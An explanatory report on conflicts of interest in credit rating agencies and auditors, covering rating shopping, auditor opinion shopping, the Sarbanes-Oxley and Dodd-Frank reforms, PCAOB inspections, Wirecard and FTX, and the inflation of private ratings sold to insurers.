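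Bolton and colleagues find that, under a wide range of assumptions, two competing agencies serve the market worse than one. A simplified example with honest agencies shows how. Half of all investments are good, and each agency judges any investment correctly 80 percent of the time. With one agency, 20 of every 100 investments rated good are bad. With two, a bad investment has a 36 percent chance of getting at least one good rating, and a good investment has a 96 percent chance. If issuers shop for ratings and publish only the good ones, about 27 of every 100 investments with a published good rating are bad. If investors could see both ratings and bought only when both were good, the number would fall to about 6.

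### When the rater moves its answer

A rating agency that expects to lose a deal may change its rating to win it, which economists call catering. Catering is hard to separate from shopping, since agencies cater only because their clients can shop, but the two need different remedies. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency paid before it gives its rating has no reason to inflate that rating, but issuers can still hide the ratings they dislike.

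Griffin and colleagues looked for evidence to distinguish the two. If the agencies kept to their standards and banks merely shopped, a CDO rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than one with a single AAA, which had probably failed to get the other. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since across 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they accepted yields about 4 to 5 basis points lower when both agencies had rated the deal. On a typical AAA tranche of $547 million lasting seven years, 4 basis points come to about $1.5 million, three times the fee for another rating.

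But the CDOs with both ratings did worse. After adjusting for each deal's year, type and yield, Griffin and colleagues found that deals with one rating had a little over a third the odds of an "event of default", a breach of conditions in the CDO's own prospectus. Benmelech and Dlugosz had earlier found the opposite, that tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded. But they studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues' comparison is also limited, because only about one CDO in nine had a single rating and those deals may have been unusual in other ways.

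Griffin and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of the assets' default probability differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57 percent. Under the same model, the two sets of assumptions produced AAA tranches that differed in size by about 10 percent, but the AAA tranches the agencies actually approved were typically the same size.

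The agencies reached the same answer by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10 percent larger than S&P's model did, S&P tended to approve one 7 percent larger than its own model allowed. If S&P's model allowed $400 million and Moody's allowed $440 million, S&P would on average have added about $28 million. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's also adjusted upward, by about half as much.

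As in Griffin and Tang's study of a single agency, the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered larger downgrades, so the adjustments are less likely to have been honest corrections to the model. When S&P was initially more pessimistic about the assets than Moody's, it later downgraded the deal further than Moody's did, and vice versa. The agencies seem to have gone back to their models' original results.

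Moody's did not disclose its model's results, so Griffin and colleagues had to reconstruct them from its published method. Even so, it is hard to explain why one agency's adjustments would follow its competitor's assumptions unless it was trying to match the competitor. Pure shopping doesn't predict that pattern. It also doesn't fit the fact that Moody's and S&P both rated about 85 percent of AAA CDO money, because a bank that published both ratings can't have hidden the less favourable one.

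### What happened when Fitch grew

Corporate bonds provide a separate test of the effects of competition. Fitch was a small agency until new managers refinanced it in 1989, and it later grew through mergers. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in the main transport industries.

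Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed where Fitch gained market share. The ratings rose, explained less of the difference in yields between bonds, and became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment grades, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

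Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries whose companies were already hard to judge. Company accounts predicted defaults no less accurately where Fitch had a larger market share. Fitch's share also did not follow growth in borrowing or profits.

Shopping does not explain the result either. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95 percent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers weren't dropping one of them in favour of Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition made a good reputation less valuable. In the earlier example, an agency with 1,000 to lose and a 10 percent chance of exposure has an expected loss of 100 from giving way, so it refuses a client worth 80. If a competitor takes a third of its future business, that expected loss falls to 67, and it stops refusing the client.

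A third agency could still matter at the border between investment grade and junk. Until July 2005, a leading bond index run by Lehman Brothers classed a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. It then switched to the middle of the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. If Moody's and S&P had placed a bond on opposite sides of the border, an investment-grade rating from Fitch could now lift it out of junk, while a junk rating would leave it there. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that found some evidence of shopping near this border.

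*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), an antitrust essay, quotes a 2007 memo in which Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, suggested that competition might penalise good ratings. He wrote that accuracy had "surprisingly few friends". As the head of a dominant agency, he had an obvious interest in this view, but Becker and Milbourn's results support it.

### The case for more competition

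Before the crisis, most regulators expected competition to improve ratings. They argued that an agency with captive customers can be slow or careless without losing them, while a newcomer has to earn investors' trust by being more accurate. Some evidence supports this. Griffin and colleagues cite work by Xia that found S&P's corporate ratings improved when they faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. The improvement was larger for companies that outsiders find hard to assess.

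Unsolicited ratings, which an agency publishes without the issuer's request, could discipline other agencies. An issuer gains less from hiding a bad grade if another agency may publish one anyway. But the agency needs information, and somebody has to cover its costs. US rules now require issuers of pooled securities to share their data with agencies they have not hired, but GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings*, an opinion piece, calls the rule a "damp squib" because agencies have had little interest in working for free. An agency can also threaten an issuer with a harsh unsolicited rating to win a fee.

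New agencies that depend on issuers have a poorer record. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the Canadian agency DBRS rated governments relatively leniently as it expanded, though regulatory pressure reduced its incentive to inflate ratings. Fitch also depended on issuers' fees, whereas Egan-Jones's customers were investors, who would lose money on a bad rating. New agencies probably improve ratings when issuers can neither hire nor silence them, and harm ratings when issuers choose them.

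### Changing auditors before a bad opinion

A company has only one main auditor at a time and must publish that auditor's opinion, so it can't collect several opinions and publish only the best one. But it usually learns what the auditor intends to write before the auditor signs. Opinion shopping means dismissing the auditor at that point, or threatening to, in the hope of a more favorable opinion.

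A company facing a going-concern warning might ask other firms how they would view its prospects, and replace its auditor with one that sounds more lenient. The new firm has to learn the business, and professional standards require it to ask the old auditor about the reasons for the change. A listed US company must also disclose whether it consulted the new firm about the disputed matter during the previous two years. A company can avoid all of this by only threatening to switch. If the auditor gives in to keep the client, which is called catering, outsiders see only a clean opinion.

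It is hard to tell whether changing auditors helps a company get a clean report. A struggling company might have a 70 percent chance of a bad report if it keeps its auditor and a 55 percent chance if it changes. If it changes, it will still probably get a bad report. Someone who compared its reports before and after might conclude that it had gained nothing, even though changing improved its chance of a clean report.

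Clive Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, tried to solve this problem with data on British companies. He estimated how a company's circumstances and a change of auditor affected its chance of an unfavourable report, then predicted what report each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. He predicted more unfavourable reports than the companies actually got, and concluded that opinion shopping succeeds. His test includes companies that kept their auditors, since a company with a relatively lenient auditor has good reason to stay.

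The conclusion depends on how well his model captures what auditors know about their clients. An auditor may also have chosen to leave a risky client, which would not be shopping. And when a company kept its auditor and got a clean report, the data don't show whether the auditor gave in to a threat or had no objection.

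## The audit rules written after Enron

A client's threat to change auditors works best when the managers whose figures are in dispute also choose the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, took that choice away from the managers of US listed companies. It also limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients and set up a public board to inspect auditors' work.

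Until then the United States had mostly relied on accountants to police themselves, with the large firms reviewing one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. According to *Enron* (Anderson, 2002), a chronology prepared for Congress, the SEC had proposed in 2000 to bar accounting firms from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audited, and the profession replied that this would significantly harm the industry. The SEC settled for narrower limits and the disclosure of fees.

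### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Under the act, an audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and settles its disputes with management. Three weeks earlier, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had recommended that audit committees hire and fire auditors. But the change works only if directors use this power, and Enron's audit committee had seldom sought out Andersen.

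Some evidence suggests that they do. In 2025 the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 heads of audit committees. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that they described regular contact with their auditors between meetings, and that 90 percent had discussed the hardest judgments in the audit. But they were describing their own diligence to a regulator. They also said that informal talks with managers help them assess the auditor, so a manager who dislikes an auditor can still complain to the people who decide whether to keep it.

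The auditor must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with managers, and which one it prefers. Enron's directors might not have heard Carl Bass's objections even under this rule, because Andersen had overruled him and its official view was that the accounting was acceptable.

The best-known part of the act bars auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit: bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management and recruitment, investment services, and legal or expert work unrelated to the audit. Tax advice is still allowed if the audit committee approves it. The ban would have ended the "integrated audit" at Enron, but it doesn't clearly cover the advice that committed Andersen to the Raptors, because auditors may still discuss with a client how to account for a deal before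 it is signed. Since most studies of consulting fees found little damage to the typical audit, the ban probably changed ordinary audits less than its fame suggests.

The rules also require the partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to hand over the client after five years, down from the profession's earlier limit of seven. A partner near the end of her term has little to lose by upsetting a client she must give up anyway, although the colleagues who will inherit the client may still want to keep it. David Duncan took over the Enron account in 1997, so a five-year limit would have let him stay through the 2001 audit.

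The act also deals with auditors who hope for a job at the client. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The rule would not have affected Richard Causey, the Enron chief accountant who refused to reconsider Bass's removal, because he had left Andersen years before he got the post.

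The act also requires managers to report each year on the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a second signature on large payments. At larger companies, the auditor must give its own opinion on those controls. This lets the auditor refuse earlier and with less harm to the client, since it can reject the controls while still approving the accounts. Congress later exempted small companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion on controls because of the expense.

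In response to the shredding at Andersen, Congress also made it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

### What Congress left alone

Companies still pay their own auditors. Congress considered using government auditors in 1933 but chose private firms. In 2002 it changed who chooses the auditor on the company's behalf. The argument was that the fee comes out of the shareholders' money, so directors who represent the shareholders should decide which firm earns it. The Senate subcommittee did not recommend a different payer either.

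Congress also let companies keep the same audit firm indefinitely. John Biggs, who ran the pension fund TIAA-CREF, wanted companies to change firms periodically, as his fund did. Accounting firms objected that a new auditor makes more mistakes because it doesn't know the business. The act left the question to Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, which advised against compulsory rotation in 2003. The large accounting firms it surveyed expected a new auditor's first audit to cost over 20 percent more. Those firms had an interest in the answer, but DeAngelo's model also assumes that learning a new client's business is expensive. The new board raised the idea again in 2011. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation, and the board dropped the project.

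### Europe's limit on how long a firm can stay

The European Union went further in 2014, with rules that took effect in 2016. Listed companies, banks and insurers must change their audit firm after ten years, though a country may allow 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years. The European Commission had proposed a six-year limit and a ban on consulting by the largest audit firms, but governments and the European Parliament softened both.

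Consulting and other permitted services may not exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron had paid Andersen $25 million a year for its audit over three years, the cap would have been $17.5 million. Enron spent $27 million on other services in 2000. A firm must also warn the audit committee if one client provides more than 15 percent of its total fees for three years in a row. Enron's share of Andersen's fees was far below that, so the rule would not have revealed how much Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

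A fixed term reduces the client rent because the auditor cannot keep the client after the term ends. In the earlier example, where a company keeps its auditor for six years, the auditor has 50 in future profit to lose after the first audit, 10 after the fifth and nothing after the sixth. If client rent makes auditors lenient, they should be strictest just before they have to leave.

Italy has made listed companies change audit firms since 1975, and for many years allowed each firm at most three terms of three years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that clients' accounts were more cautious in the third term, when the auditor could not win reappointment, than in the first two. The client-rent argument predicts this, but an auditor also knows a company better after six years, so the study can't fully separate the effects of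 independence and experience.

*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015), another Italian study, found that new auditors charged 16 percent less than normal in their first year while working 17 percent more hours, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of clients' reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than later on. Rotation seems to weaken the auditor's wish to please the client, but each change brings several years of work by auditors who are still learning.

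### A board to inspect the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit US listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. Some proposals for overseeing AI companies borrow the board's design.

Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee. The SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million for that year, with $280.3 million to come from listed companies and $25.7 million from brokers. Audit firms therefore can't cut the board's funding by withholding contributions.

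The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits and read the auditor's papers on selected parts of each. The firm then gets 30 days to contest a draft report and can ask the SEC to review the final findings before publication. The board keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then.

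The PCAOB can also fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing, and cancel a firm's registration, which would end its work for listed companies. Its fines have been modest. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the board imposed $83 million in fines in auditing cases under Erica Williams, its chair from January 2022 to July 2025, and that this was 76 percent of the total in its 23-year history. That puts the total at about $109 million, roughly what Enron paid Andersen in two years. The largest fine up to 2024, $25 million, was for cheating in training exams at KPMG's Dutch firm.

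Cancelling a big firm's registration would hurt far more, but it would leave the largest companies with three firms to choose from instead of four. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for that reason. If the firms know this, the most severe penalty has little effect on how they treat clients.

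### Whether inspections improve audits

The best studies of inspections are mostly favourable. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the act. Those that left tended to be weaker, and their former clients were more likely to get going-concern warnings from their next auditors. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies that came under the inspection system at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements once inspections began, which suggests investors trusted the figures more.

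Inspection also seems to help auditors win clients. The board inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found in *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 percent in market share after the board published reports on them. The evidence from the United States is weaker. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that American companies did not seem to choose auditors based on inspection reports, and suggested that secrecy about quality controls made the reports less useful.

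The board's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency of the kind it lists in Part I.A of each firm's report. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, from inspections of 780 audits by 143 firms.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 26% | 13% |
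| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms inspected | 38% | 23% |

A deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes deficiencies in three of the 64 audits reviewed. Inspectors did not conclude that the firm's opinion was incorrect in any of the three. In one, at a consumer goods company, Deloitte had not tested the controls over the prices used to record some of the company's revenue, and one of its samples was too small.

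The rates also don't describe the average audit. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they looked risky, and only 12 at random. Inspectors see only the papers the auditor kept and what the company has published. If Enron hid Chewco's cash security from Andersen, inspectors would not have seen it either. They could have seen Andersen's advice on the Raptors if the firm kept it on file.

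### Why some doubt the latest figures

The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It rose sharply in Williams's first year and fell most in the year she left. Audits may have worsened and then improved, or inspectors may have become stricter and then more lenient.

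CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) makes the case that the board's inspections were lenient. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the Big Four's deficiency rate for 2025 would have been 14 to 17 percent, not 8. At Ernst & Young (EY), the rate fell from 37 percent to 28 and then to 5 in two years. The post puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest fall at 1 in 14,000. That calculation doesn't rule out a change in the kind of audits inspected, which is why the board warns against comparing years. The post also notes that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, although they shared one date the year before. It suggests that firms persuaded the board to drop some findings, but calls this speculation about a confidential process.

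Firms can get findings changed. In 2026 the PCAOB revised one published report after an SEC ruling (PCAOB, 2026). That report was apparently unrelated to the Big Four's US inspections.

CPAB (2026), the Canadian audit regulator, found significant problems in 34 percent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. Canadian audits improved in 2024, as American ones did, but hardly changed in 2025, when the US rate fell most. The two regulators inspect different companies by different methods, so this supports the doubts but doesn't settle them.

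### Wirecard and FTX

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, refused to sign its 2019 accounts. About €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian trust accounts was missing. EY had given the company clean opinions for about a decade. The European rules on rotation and fees applied, but the ten-year limit had not forced EY out before Wirecard failed. The problem seems to have been that for several years EY reportedly relied on papers from Wirecard and its trustee instead of asking the bank directly about the money, and neither rule addresses that.

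Wirecard hired a second firm, KPMG, for a special investigation in late 2019, and within six months KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's business. This is some evidence for changing firms more often than every ten years, although KPMG, unlike an ordinary new auditor, was investigating published allegations of fraud. In 2021 Germany stopped allowing longer terms. Its audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

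Most of the US rules did not apply to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022 owing customers billions of dollars. Because FTX was a private company, it did not need an independent audit committee, and the PCAOB did not inspect its audits. Its auditors still had to follow general auditing standards. The SEC alleged that one of them, Prager Metis, falsely claimed to have met those standards, lacked the skill and staff for the job, and did not understand the risk in FTX's ties to Alameda, a trading firm FTX's founder controlled. Prager Metis paid $745,000 to settle the case without admitting fault.

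### The board in 2026

In 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed the provision after its parliamentarian found that it broke the rules for budget bills (Elam, 2025). The board had less protection from the SEC, which can dismiss its members at will under a 2010 Supreme Court ruling. The board's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the members.

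The PCAOB's 2026 budget was 9.4 percent smaller than the year before. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described the fee that funds the board as a tax on companies, and said the cut did not make the board's mission less important. The board also planned to close the office that represents investors, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

Enforcement has shrunk too. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. The SEC has set up its own group to pursue bad audits, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). One argument for the move is that the board must keep its cases secret until they end, which gives accounting firms a reason to drag them out. The SEC can make its cases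 public earlier, which does more to warn investors and other clients.

The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to find risky audits, and says this could mean inspecting more of them. From 15 December 2026, firms must also follow a new quality control standard, which the SEC cleared in November (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In June, the board had proposed dropping one of the standard's strictest parts, a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

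The independence rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act remain in force. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, wants the board to give up its separate rules on independence, which he says conflict with the SEC's own. According to Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated*, supporters expect companies to have more audit firms to choose from, while critics fear weaker safeguards. Hohl denies that the SEC wants to loosen the standards. The SEC plans to update its guidance first and would not propose changes to its own rules before 2027, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders*.

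## The rating rules written after 2008

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did little about rating agencies except order the study that became the SEC's 2003 report. Congress did much more in the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on 21 July 2010. It increased the SEC's supervision of the agencies, told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, and tried to make agencies easier to sue. Issuers still pay for their own ratings, although the act ordered a study of a proposal to have someone other than the issuer choose the agency.

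### Supervision by the SEC

The act created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC, which must examine every NRSRO each year and publish a summary. The SEC can fine an agency, or suspend its official status for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate them properly. The SEC's summary of the act also lists rules on publishing performance statistics and rating methods. The SEC did not adopt most of these rules until August 2014.

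An employee who sells an agency's services may no longer help decide its ratings. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose debt she helped to rate, the agency must review her recent work on it. That review makes a lenient grade less useful to an analyst hoping for a job at a bank. The rule on sales staff has less effect, because analysts still know that a disappointed bank can hire another agency, as S&P's staff knew when they lost the Mizuho deal.

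UNSW's *SEC Reports on Examinations of Each Nationally Recognised Statistical Rating Organisation* describes a report on ten agencies that raised concerns about all of them, including apparent failures to follow their own methods. But the SEC's reports are less useful to investors than the PCAOB's inspection reports, which name the audit firm. An SEC report covering examinations from 2016 to 2021 did not identify the agencies at fault, according to HousingWire. Bradshaw (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies: Regulation and Liability*, judged that the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings neither deterred misconduct nor enforced the rules. The law still bars the SEC from regulating how agencies arrive at their ratings.

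### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its rules and use another standard of creditworthiness. Rating agencies would then depend more on investors' trust.

Bank regulators largely complied. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, now tells banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower can meet its commitments, though they may still consult ratings. The SEC removed ratings from its definition of what money market funds can buy, but funds must disclose any ratings they considered. Bradshaw concludes that the reform failed, partly because investors and regulators had grown used to ratings and found it expensive to stop using them. That seems too harsh, since a rating that a bank weighs with other evidence is worth less to an issuer than one that determines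 the bank's decision.

The order applied only to federal agencies, so state regulators could go on tying insurers' capital to ratings.

### The agencies refuse to be named

Before a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC. Auditors must consent to the use of their opinions in it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can then sue the auditors as experts if the audited figures were materially wrong, and the auditors must show that they investigated reasonably. The SEC's Rule 436(g) had long exempted nationally recognized rating agencies (NRSROs) from both the consent requirement and this liability.

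Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act ended the exemption on 22 July 2010. Chapman's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that an issuer could then include a rating only if the agency consented, and that consenting exposed the agency to liability under section 11. According to Hamilton (2011), the major agencies announced in the week before the exemption ended that they would not consent.

For asset-backed securities, which are made from pools of loans, another SEC regulation required issuers to disclose any rating on which a sale depended, so they could not leave the rating out, but they also could not print it without the agency's consent. Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* says that S&P, Moody's, Fitch and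 DBRS had withdrawn their ratings from public offering documents.

On the day the repeal took effect, SEC staff wrote to Ford that for six months they would not recommend enforcement action against issuers of asset-backed securities who left ratings out, and Ford went ahead with its sale. The agencies were still refusing in November, so the SEC (2010) extended the relief "pending further notice". It was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw it.

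The SEC's staff argued that without relief, issuers could not have sold these securities through registered offerings, and investors would have lost the protection of registration. But in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010), Cross, the SEC official in charge, acknowledged that few issuers were using the registered market at the time. She also expected little effect on corporate bonds, which came under different disclosure rules. A longer standoff might therefore have done limited damage. The Massachusetts attorney general argued in 2011 that the SEC could instead have recognised new agencies willing to accept liability, though a new agency would have needed time to win investors' trust.

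The agencies had reason to fear being sued. Suppose one earned $500,000 for rating Ford's securities and faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay investors a tenth of the $1.08 billion. Its expected cost would be $108,000, so the work would still be profitable. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected cost would be $1.08 million, more than twice the fee. A rating is also a forecast, which is harder to defend in court after a default than an audit of last year's figures. An agency could have charged more to cover the risk, but none of the large ones tried. Because they all refused, issuers could not simply hire a competitor.

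### Data for agencies that nobody hired

The SEC had already tried a different remedy in 2009, when it amended Rule 17g-5. A bank that hires an agency to rate a pooled security must now put the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where other NRSROs can use it to publish their own ratings. The SEC reasoned in its *Rule 17g-5 Supporting Statement* (2019) that a bank would find it harder to press its chosen agency for a generous grade if another agency might publish a lower one.

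Few agencies have used the data, because they earn nothing for an unsolicited rating. According to DFIN (2023), which sells software for these websites, an agency that has not been hired may use them up to ten times a year without issuing a rating. Beyond that, it must rate at least a tenth of the securities it looks at. An agency that examined 100 deals would have to produce and maintain at least ten ratings without pay. It might also offend banks whose business it wanted.

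Occasional public fights over controversial deals have continued, according to GlobalCapital. The rule has also helped agencies know that they are all getting the same information, a Fitch executive said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013). Before 2008, a bank could give different agencies different information.

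### Europe's rules

The European Union began regulating rating agencies in 2009, and in 2011 it put them under a single supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). In 2013 it added rules on rotation and civil liability.

Rotation applies only to resecuritizations, such as CDOs made from tranches of other mortgage securities. An issuer must change agencies after four years, and the old agency may then have to wait up to four years to return. There has been little opportunity to see whether rotation makes agencies stricter, because issuers sold few resecuritizations after the crisis and the EU has banned most new ones since 2019.

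The European liability rule lets investors and issuers claim damages if an agency broke one of a list of rules, deliberately or through gross negligence, and the breach affected the rating. Investors must also show that they reasonably relied on the rating. Under section 11 the agency would have had to prove that it had taken care, so the European rule is much less demanding for agencies, and they kept issuing ratings in Europe.

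ESMA has fined agencies for conflicts of interest. According to The Conversation, in 2019 it fined Fitch's companies in Britain, France and Spain €5.132 million for rating three organisations, including the carmaker Renault, while someone who indirectly owned 20 percent of each Fitch company sat on the organisations' boards. A supervisor can confirm a breach like that from a list of shareholders and directors, but it would be much harder to prove that an analyst softened a grade to keep a client.

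### What S&P and Moody's paid

The largest penalties for the mortgage ratings came from lawsuits under older laws. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that business concerns had affected its decisions about rating models, but did not admit breaking the law. It also paid $125 million to CalPERS, a Californian pension fund. In January 2017 Moody's paid $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia, and acknowledged that it had used more lenient standards than it had published for some securities.

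The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put Moody's revenue from pooled securities at $199 million in 2000 and $887 million in 2006. The settlement was slightly less than the 2006 figure. If revenue grew evenly, Moody's took in about $3.8 billion over those seven years. Even if only half of that was profit, it would have been more than twice the settlement. Some of the revenue came from sound securities, so this overstates what Moody's gained from bad ratings.

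S&P rated about as many mortgage securities as Moody's. If it earned similar amounts from them, the $1.5 billion it paid was less than two years of that revenue at the peak. It paid about eight years after issuing the ratings, when many of the managers who had earned bonuses on them had probably left.

### Private ratings for insurers

Private credit consists mainly of loans that investment funds and other nonbank lenders make directly to companies. Life insurers buy a great deal of it. Axios' *The overlooked private credit risk is in life insurance* (2026) cites an estimate of $849 billion in 2024, more than double the 2014 figure.

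An insurer that buys such a loan can use a private letter rating, which the agency discloses only to the party that pays and a few others. The insurer files the rating with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. The NAIC converts the grade into a capital charge, the amount the insurer must hold against possible losses. A $100 million bond graded BBB currently requires about $1.5 million of capital, before allowances for diversification, and one graded BB, three notches lower, requires about $4.5 million. An insurer can therefore gain from a lenient grade even if it knows the grade is wrong.

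Small agencies issue most private ratings. Institutional Investor cites a count by the International Monetary Fund in which the three big agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in 2023, the same as in 2019, while specialist firms rated about 7,000. One is Egan-Jones, whose competition had improved S&P's corporate ratings when investors were paying Egan-Jones for accuracy. Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, a Swedish account of a Financial Times interview, says Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is roughly one rating per analyst every two working days. Egan-Jones's founder, Sean Egan, attributes this output to investment in technology, including AI, and says his critics are hostile to the technology.

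In August 2026 the SEC refused to recognise Egan-Jones's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities. Egan-Jones's application contained inaccurate information, according to *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026). Egan-Jones (2026) replied that its registrations for corporate, financial and insurance ratings still stood.

### How inflated the private ratings are

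Three studies have estimated the gap between private ratings and stricter ones.

In 2024, the NAIC published a report comparing private ratings with its own staff's assessments. The report was the most direct test, but the NAIC withdrew it after a backlash, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a leading private rater, later accused Fitch of using the withdrawn figures to win business from smaller agencies.

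Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School published the second study in 2026. They found that insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025. Insurers later wrote down these bonds more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, but agencies downgraded them less often.

In *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Drexler and Polacek (2026) looked at defaults instead. Each year, 0.43 percent of privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted, compared with 0.09 percent of publicly rated ones.

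| Study | Evidence used | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC, withdrawn | Its staff's own grades | 2.74 notches on average, 3.01 at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones |
| Li, Oh and Ricciardi | Insurers' write-downs | 2.5 to 3.3 notches |
| Drexler and Polacek | Defaults | About 1 notch overall, 3 for investment-grade bonds |

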